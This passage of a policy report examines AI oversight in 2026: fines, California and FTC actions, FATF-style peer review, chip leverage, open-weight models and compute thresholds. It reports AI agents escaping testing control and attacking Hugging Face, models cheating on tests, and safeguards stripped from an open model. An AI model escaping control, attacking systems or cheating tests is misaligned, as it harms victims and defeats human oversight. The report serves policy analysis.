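A fixed cap is also hardest on the smallest companies it covers. For a developer with revenue of $500 million, the level at which most of the state duties begin, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue, a hundred times OpenAI's share.

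There is a case for modest penalties in a first law that mostly requires companies to publish documents, since few people would want to ruin a company over a late report. That case is weaker when the missing document concerns a serious danger. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI may have broken SB 53 by releasing new models without risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If a court agreed and counted this as one violation, ten minutes of OpenAI's revenue would cover the maximum penalty.

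Victims cannot sue under these laws. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits, and that only the attorney general can seek civil penalties in California, though whistleblowers there can sue over retaliation. A company in Hugging Face's position would have to sue under ordinary law, such as negligence.

### Why speed matters as much as size

Suppose a safeguard would delay a new model by three months and cost the developer $500 million in sales. If the developer skips it, there is a 20% chance that a regulator will eventually impose a fine of $1.5 billion. The expected fine is:

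0.2 × $1.5 billion = $300 million

A company that cared only about money would skip the safeguard. But if the regulator could take the model off the market within two weeks, the company would gain very little by releasing it early, even without a fine.

California has moved quickly by legal standards. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. The state announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued on 16 November, 118 days after the disclosure, and the case has barely begun.

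A late fine can still deter other companies, but it cannot recover a stolen model or undo a break-in. By the time a court upholds the fine, the developer may have replaced the model several times. The Commission's power to order interim measures may therefore matter more than the size of its fines, though it has not yet used that power on a frontier model.

### Using laws that were not written for AI

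*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, the Hugging Face break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is still suing OpenAI over the break-in, under the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. These laws have no compute threshold and can apply to a model that nobody outside the company has used.

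California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, after OpenAI had ignored or missed signs of earlier escapes. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how closely it controlled its tests. OpenAI has told the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

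*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices in question. OpenAI replies that the state is singling it out over a problem every major lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. The objection about being singled out may be a reason to investigate other labs too, but it does not rebut the charge that OpenAI misled people.

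California's unfair competition law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, less than SB 53's maximum, but the total depends on how courts count violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, in a case the state had filed in 2016. The penalty was that large because the courts counted misleading communications individually.

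Bonta's complaint also shows how hard it is to investigate a developer from outside. Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has ruled on the accusation. If it is true, a state with subpoena powers got less from OpenAI than METR and Redwood got by invitation.

The federal government is also using general law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, began investigating AI companies in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The investigation became public a day after the White House accord (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*).

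On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each, covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic has said that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). At that point the FTC was still gathering evidence, a step before any lawsuit.

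Like California, the FTC could give voluntary pledges some legal force, because a company that breaks a public promise may be deceiving its customers. Stan reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force that set the accord's deadlines. He will therefore know which companies miss them.

However, the agency usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook agreed to such an order on privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion for violating it in 2019. The fine was about 9% of Facebook's revenue in the previous year, three times the maximum percentage under the AI Act, but it came seven years after the order. In the meantime, an outside auditor hired by Facebook reported that the company's privacy controls were working.

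Broad powers also leave officials a lot of choice about whom to pursue. Anthropic has warned investors that it expects disproportionate government scrutiny. The FTC's investigation also covers METR (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). METR may have useful evidence, but if prosecutors regularly obtain evaluators' files, developers will be more careful about what they show evaluators. That is another reason to give evaluators a legal right of access.

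In the most ambitious case, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that they asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. They also rely on the unfair competition law, and cite actual cyberattacks and the companies' own warnings about the technology. A day later, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

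Private plaintiffs under this law have to show that they themselves lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work. This argument is plausible because California's Supreme Court accepted a similar one from a doctors' association in 2023. Persuading a judge to freeze an industry would be harder. Bonta's suit asks for changes to one company's testing, which a court can define and supervise much more easily.

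Courts are partly filling a gap left by Congress. OpenAI and Anthropic support a broad AI bill, but it has not passed, according to Barmann (2026) in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. Democrats won control of Congress in November and say they want to regulate AI, though President Trump could veto what they pass.

### When a regulator does nothing

Banking has long had a similar problem, because a country can pass a good law against money laundering and never prosecute anyone. In 1989 the G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards and reviews whether countries meet them. Its members include the United States and China, and regional partner bodies extend its standards to more than 200 countries and territories.

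Experts from other countries carry out each review. They read the country's laws, visit to interview officials and banks, and rate both its rules and its results. The members then discuss and adopt the report. A country with serious weaknesses usually gets about a year to make progress. If it does not, the FATF can put it on a public "grey list" with an action plan. The worst cases go on a "black list", and the FATF asks governments to make their banks take extra precautions with those countries or restrict business with them.

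The FATF cannot fine anyone, so it relies on banks and investors to ask more questions, charge more or leave. Julia Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listing led banks to move resources out of the countries listed and led many more countries to criminalise terrorist financing. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in the International Monetary Fund paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP after a country was grey-listed. For an economy of $100 billion, that is $7.6 billion, far more than any penalty in the AI laws. The estimate is uncertain because countries on the list often have other troubles that would put off investors.

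The side effects are serious too. Some banks find it cheaper to drop whole groups of customers than to check them, which hurts charities and migrants sending money home. The FATF began studying these unintended consequences in 2021. Listing also encourages countries to write laws they do not use. The FATF reported in 2022 that satisfactory compliance on paper had risen from 36% to 76% in a decade, but many countries still struggled to act effectively. ICAO's aviation audits show the same pattern.

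Powerful countries face less pressure. No G7 country has been on the FATF grey list. In 2016 FATF reviewers gave the United States their lowest mark on recording who really owns companies. Congress passed a law to fix this, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering, decides by consensus. That rule would be a bigger problem for an AI body, because most frontier developers are in the United States and China, and the body could hardly list either country. It could still publish figures on each national authority, such as how many incident reports it followed up and how long it took. Other members could then decide individually, without a vote, to repeat tests from a weak authority instead of accepting them. Repeating the tests would delay that country's developers and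 add to their expenses, but it would not cut off every small company based there.

### Market access and chips

A state that never joined the agreement is not bound by it, so other governments' leverage has to come from what that state or its companies want from them, such as market access. The EU can already exclude a model from its market, even if the developer's home government objects. If a developer had annual revenue of $50 billion and earned a fifth of it in the EU, losing that market would cost it $10 billion a year, nearly seven times the maximum fine.

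But European businesses that had built products on the model would suffer as well, and the developer's home government might retaliate. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules, in his view, discriminated against American technology companies. A threat of exclusion is credible only if a government can withstand the consequences of carrying it out. Several countries acting together could withstand them more easily, particularly if they accepted the same replacement models. Even then, a developer could keep a dangerous model for internal use without losing sales.

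Restricting chips also affects a developer's internal models, because those need chips too. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, which ties chip exports to approved oversight, would put the most pressure on a country that wants to build frontier models but cannot make advanced chips.

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, are harder to pressure by withholding chips. American companies design most of the leading chips, and the US government strongly influences where they go. The Netherlands and Taiwan control essential steps in making them, so in theory they could put pressure on the United States, but both depend on it for their security. China has been under American chip controls since 2022, so it has less to lose from another ban and more reason to invest in its own chip industry.

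An offer of chips might do more than a threat to get China to comply. In December 2025 the Trump administration said it would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. Washington could instead have asked for inspections of the data centres that received the chips. Members of Congress who oppose any such sales would object, and China might refuse. But the deal shows the United States is willing to attach conditions to chip exports.

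A cut-off also works slowly, because the chips a country already has keep running. If its rivals double their computing power every year, its computing power relative to theirs falls to half after one year and a quarter after two. That may be enough to discourage a country from leaving an agreement, but it would not stop a training run that takes a month.

An AI agreement needs careful rules on withdrawal. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state withdraw with three months' notice, a provision North Korea used in 2003 before testing a bomb in 2006. With 100,000 chips, a country could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. An AI agreement could require a year's notice and keep inspectors in any data centre that had received chips under the agreement, even after the state left. A government could still expel the inspectors, but the other governments would know at once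 that something was wrong.

### Can reputation do the work instead?

Supporters of voluntary schemes argue that companies have plenty to lose even without fines, because customers can leave, investors can demand answers, and insurers can refuse to cover a careless developer. Some evidence for this comes from steps that companies took without a regulator's order. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Within weeks both OpenAI and Anthropic had promised outside evaluators employee-like access.

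Insurers have a good record in another dangerous industry. From 1866 the Hartford Steam Boiler company inspected the boilers it insured, because it would have to pay if one exploded. An AI insurer would have a similar reason to inspect a developer's monitoring. But the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several insurers, including WR Berkley and Great American, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Insurers need records of past losses to set a price, and developers hold most of those records. A very large disaster could also cost more than any insurer or developer could pay.

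The argument is probably weakest on customers. They have good reason to leave a developer whose product leaks their data, but neither Hugging Face nor Medicare was harmed as a customer, and a business that used ChatGPT to write its emails would have noticed no difference.

Reputational pressure also depends on people learning about incidents. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in promptly, but Australia waited almost three months for news of the Medicare breach. OpenAI gave its count of more than 80 losses of control to a prosecutor who was already investigating the company. A developer that reports every incident can look worse than one that reports none. Voluntary pressure would work much better if the law required all developers to report incidents, so that customers and insurers could compare them on the same basis.

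## Which developers, models and countries are left out?

OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers in all the main oversight schemes. The leading Chinese developers have signed none of them, and most other companies have joined only some.

In the table below, the EU Code entries come from the signatory list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, as of September 2026, and the Paris Call entries come from the Canadian and Dutch governments' lists. For the White House accord, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) names the person who signed for each company. The American states publish no list of the developers their laws cover, so that column is a judgement based on revenue and likely training compute. The last column relies on public announcements.

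| Developer | EU Code | White House accord | Paris Call | US state laws | Embedded assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly | Short pilot; more access promised |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly | METR on site; Accenture engaged |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No | Almost certainly | None announced |
| Meta | No | Yes | No | Almost certainly | None announced |
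| SpaceX (xAI) | Safety chapter only | Yes | No | Almost certainly | None announced, but Musk is supportive |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear | None announced, but Nadella is supportive |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | Unclear | None announced |
| Mistral | Yes | No | Yes | Probably too small for the main duties | None announced |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu | No | No | No | Unclear | None announced |

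Meta signed the White House accord but not the Code, and Microsoft did the reverse. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the accord, then wrote and circulated the draft, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but their companies did not sign. The accord has no penalties, whereas a regulator uses the Code to judge compliance with a law. Meta can still sign the Code, which has no deadline for signing, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

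Counting signatures is not very informative. Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, and the September 2026 list has 21, plus xAI. But the large developers all stayed on the list, and most of the other signatories have never trained a frontier model.

Federal testing fills some of the gaps. In May 2026 the US government signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Including OpenAI and Anthropic, at least five companies take part, all voluntarily.

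The uneven coverage also distorts what the public knows. Most of the evidence about agents escaping from tests comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, partly because they have disclosed incidents and given outsiders access. If another company reports no incidents for a year, its agents may have behaved well, or nobody may have been looking. In Gray Swan's tests, models from Google and xAI cheated far more often than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, yet neither company has announced an embedded assessment.

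### What Chinese developers face at home

Chinese developers, unlike American ones, need official approval to launch a chatbot in their own country. Since August 2023, a company offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to assess the service's safety and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials test the model themselves by asking it questions, and can keep it off the market. By the end of March 2025, they had registered 346 services.

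A national standard that took effect in November 2025 specifies what companies should test. It lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of people's rights. Companies need at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable. They also need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. The standard is formally a recommendation, but companies follow it because regulators use it when deciding on registration.

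This is real testing before release, and a regulator can act on the result, but it mainly covers what a chatbot says. A model could pass and still be able to hack into a bank, because questions and answers don't measure what an agent can do with tools. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, discusses loss of control and help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, but it is guidance and sets no level of capability at which a company must stop.

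The registration rules also exclude companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. They therefore do not cover models used only inside a company or offered only outside mainland China.

Chinese companies have made voluntary promises that partly overlap with those of Western companies. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance. They promised to have people attack their models to find weaknesses, to set up safety teams and to be more open about their work. Zhipu had also signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. But none of the twelve safety frameworks that METR counted in 2025 came from a Chinese company, so outsiders had little to hold these companies to.

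Organizations outside the companies do some testing. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published tests of Chinese and foreign models in areas including hacking, biological risks and self-replication. Its researchers could compare finished models but did not have the kind of access METR has at Anthropic.

### Open-weight models before and after release

Evaluators can test an open-weight model before its release much as they would any other, but they should give its safeguards little credit, since anyone who downloads the model can try to remove them. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, the company trained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to estimate how capable an attacker could make it. Such a test can still underestimate the danger, because someone may later find a better training method.

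After releasing an open-weight model, a developer cannot recall it, repair every copy or see what people do with it. The House committees' November 2026 report on Chinese models describes a new open-weight model from Zhipu that initially refused about 95% of requests in a test of its safeguards. Removing most of those safeguards cost an estimated $4,400 and cut the refusal rate to between 3 and 6%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

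An American developer reported in September that the Zhipu model could build complete cyber exploits by itself, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that Mythos Preview had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. If the comparison is right, restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders about five months to prepare. That time was useful, but more oversight of the American company could not have extended it.

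The committee also cites public reports that an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If the model was a downloaded copy, DeepSeek could not have cut off the attacker's access.

Ordinary American businesses use Chinese models too. According to the report, as cited in Bot Mutiny, these models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading open-model repository over the previous year. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen to run an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarize about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

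The download figure is probably a poor measure of actual use, because a company can download a model once and run it a million times a day, or use software that downloads a new copy every night. Spending is no better a measure. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash paid the Chinese developers nothing. The two Republican chairs behind the report also presented their three companies as illustrations, so the examples are not evidence of how common the practice is.

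Even a model's users may not know where it came from. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a base model from Moonshot AI. According to the House report, the public found out only when an independent developer identified the base model.

*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairs want a standard for recording where models come from, an "AI bill of materials" listing the components in an AI product, and systematic evaluation of Chinese models. The list would help a regulator find out which models Airbnb or Cursor is running, but it wouldn't affect criminals who download a model, because they wouldn't submit a list. Systematic evaluation is probably more useful, and American officials could do it without permission from Beijing or the developers.

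### The case for openness

That freedom to test is one of the best arguments for open-weight models. In September 2025 CAISI, the federal testing centre, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. Under a common jailbreaking technique, one of them complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Readers might suspect bias because CAISI has a stated aim of promoting American AI. Anyone with enough computing power can check the result by downloading the DeepSeek model and repeating the test, which nobody outside Anthropic can do with an unreleased version of Claude.

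The International Network depended on the same freedom when it used open models in its joint tests. Researchers can also examine an open model's inner workings, and later evaluators can retest exactly the same version, whereas a commercial service can change without notice.

Users gain as well. The House committees accept that running Chinese models on American servers substantially reduces the risk of user data going straight to China. A hospital with its own copy of a model keeps its system if a foreign supplier raises prices or withdraws. If only a few companies control the most capable models, they gain a lot of power over everyone else, and a safety rule could unintentionally increase that power.

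Defenders of openness also argue that regulators should consider how much danger a release adds to what people can already do. An open model that explains well-known chemistry adds very little. Zhipu's model is a harder case, because the closest American equivalent had been available only to selected users. Treating both kinds of release alike would either burden thousands of harmless models or ignore the few dangerous ones.

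A reasonable compromise would exempt most open models but require outside tests before release for those near the frontier in hacking or biology. Evaluators would test these models with their safeguards removed. If they found a serious new ability, the developer could delay the release for a few months while software companies fixed the flaws the model had found. This would not work for developers outside the agreement, and the delay would not help much unless Zhipu took part.

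But this openness may not last. The House committee notes that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. If it did, foreign evaluators would lose one of their few independent sources of information about Chinese AI.

### Why fixed compute thresholds lose coverage

A compute threshold is meant to catch dangerous models, but developers keep reaching the same ability with less compute. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which would halve the compute needed every six months.

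If a certain ability took 10^26 FLOP when California's law took effect in January 2026, then after t months, with a halving time of h months, it takes:

10^26 × 2^(−t/h)

| Date | Halving every 14 months | Every 8 months | Every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 5.5 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| January 2028 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| January 2029 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 6.8 × 10^23 |

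Illinois's yearly audits begin in January 2028. By then, on the middle estimate, a developer could use an eighth of the compute to match a model that was just large enough to fall under the law in 2026, and the new model would not trigger an audit. The Epoch estimate covers models up to 2023, before reinforcement learning became so important. METR's finding that extra compute did not explain Anthropic's recent acceleration suggests that the halving time may now be shorter.

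Chinese developers have been especially good at economising. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Newer Chinese models may have used much more, so the table leaves their position under the state laws unclear.

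Many more models will probably pass the American threshold in the next few years. This partly supports the usual defence of a fixed threshold, that leading companies spend their savings on even stronger models, so it continues to catch the frontier. But many of the models that pass it will be unremarkable by then, while a dangerous specialist model could stay below it, so a regulator would have more paperwork and worse coverage.

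The EU partly addresses this problem by letting the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute was below the threshold, for example after an alert from the Scientific Panel. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them. The European approach is faster, but only if someone has tested the small model and noticed what it can do.

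### Models the public never uses

Oversight of a model used only inside a company varies by jurisdiction. The American state laws require summaries of the risks, the EU's powers over such models are legally uncertain, and China's registration rules do not apply. An embedded evaluator can examine such a model directly, but most developers have none. Outsiders have also seen some non-public evidence at Google and Meta, which took part in METR's pilot assessment early in 2026.

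Military and intelligence models are even harder to oversee. The AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity by the federal government. Yet the suppliers are largely the same companies that develop civilian frontier models. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

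A company that sells its ordinary model to an army still has to meet the European duties, because it also sells the model to civilians. That reasoning does not cover a special version built for government customers. Anthropic said in June 2025 that the models it had built for American national security customers refuse less often when they work with classified information. Fewer refusals make sense for an analyst, but tests of the public model may not show how the version an intelligence agency uses behaves.

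Governments have understandable reasons for these exemptions. A public report on a military model could show an enemy how to defeat it, and few states would open a classified network to foreign inspectors. But an agent on a classified network can misread its instructions just as one at OpenAI can, and the damage could be worse.

The exemptions would also weaken any agreement to limit training. If military runs did not count, a government could avoid the limit by calling its largest run military. Rivals would therefore have to include armed forces in the compute total, even if they never learned what the models were for. For safety testing, it would be more realistic for each country to use its own security-cleared evaluators, independent of the unit that bought the model, and to send other governments a short warning when a failure could affect them.

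### Countries without a testing institute

The International Network has one African member, Kenya, and none from Latin America or South Asia. India is not a member, although it announced an AI safety institute in January 2025 that would work through universities and other research bodies. The second joint test included Telugu, which some 80 million people speak, mostly in India, but no South Asian government took part.

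More countries take part when a text requires less of them. France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in February 2025, which had participants from more than 100 countries and produced the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The statement did not set up any testing, and its endorsers included Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Mexico and Uruguay. Kenya and South Africa support the 2026 Call for Control. Sierra Leone is on the Dutch list of Paris Call signatories, but neither official list includes a country from Latin America or South Asia.

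These countries have practical reasons to want their own tests. The Network's tests found weak safeguards against jailbreaking in Kiswahili. A fraud test written in London may also leave out how people in Nairobi send money by phone, or which officials criminals there impersonate.

For open-weight models, computing power need not be the main obstacle. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 13 chips, or in practice two servers with eight each. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip per hour, a month of continuous testing would cost:

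16 × $2.50 × 720 ≈ $29,000

Many governments could afford that. Hiring and keeping people who can design good tests is likely to be harder, because AI companies pay them far more. Several countries could share a team, and the UK institute already gives away its testing software.

Even with enough money, a small institute needs the developer's permission to test a closed model before release, and the developer has little commercial reason to spend time on it. A larger institute could host the test. Kenya could send its tasks to London, where staff would run them on the unreleased model and return the transcripts without giving Kenya the model. Kenya would need the right to choose its questions, have the test rerun and publish the result after removing anything dangerous. Otherwise it would again be supplying local knowledge for a study that somebody else controls.

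In the Paris Call, as published by the Government of the Netherlands, the signatories only "recognize the role" that the Network can play in making methods and results more accessible across regions. They promise no places, money or models. If the Network's members do not offer these, the organisation that 29 countries agreed to found in Shanghai could become the more attractive partner, and that organisation's members might then learn to test AI by different standards.
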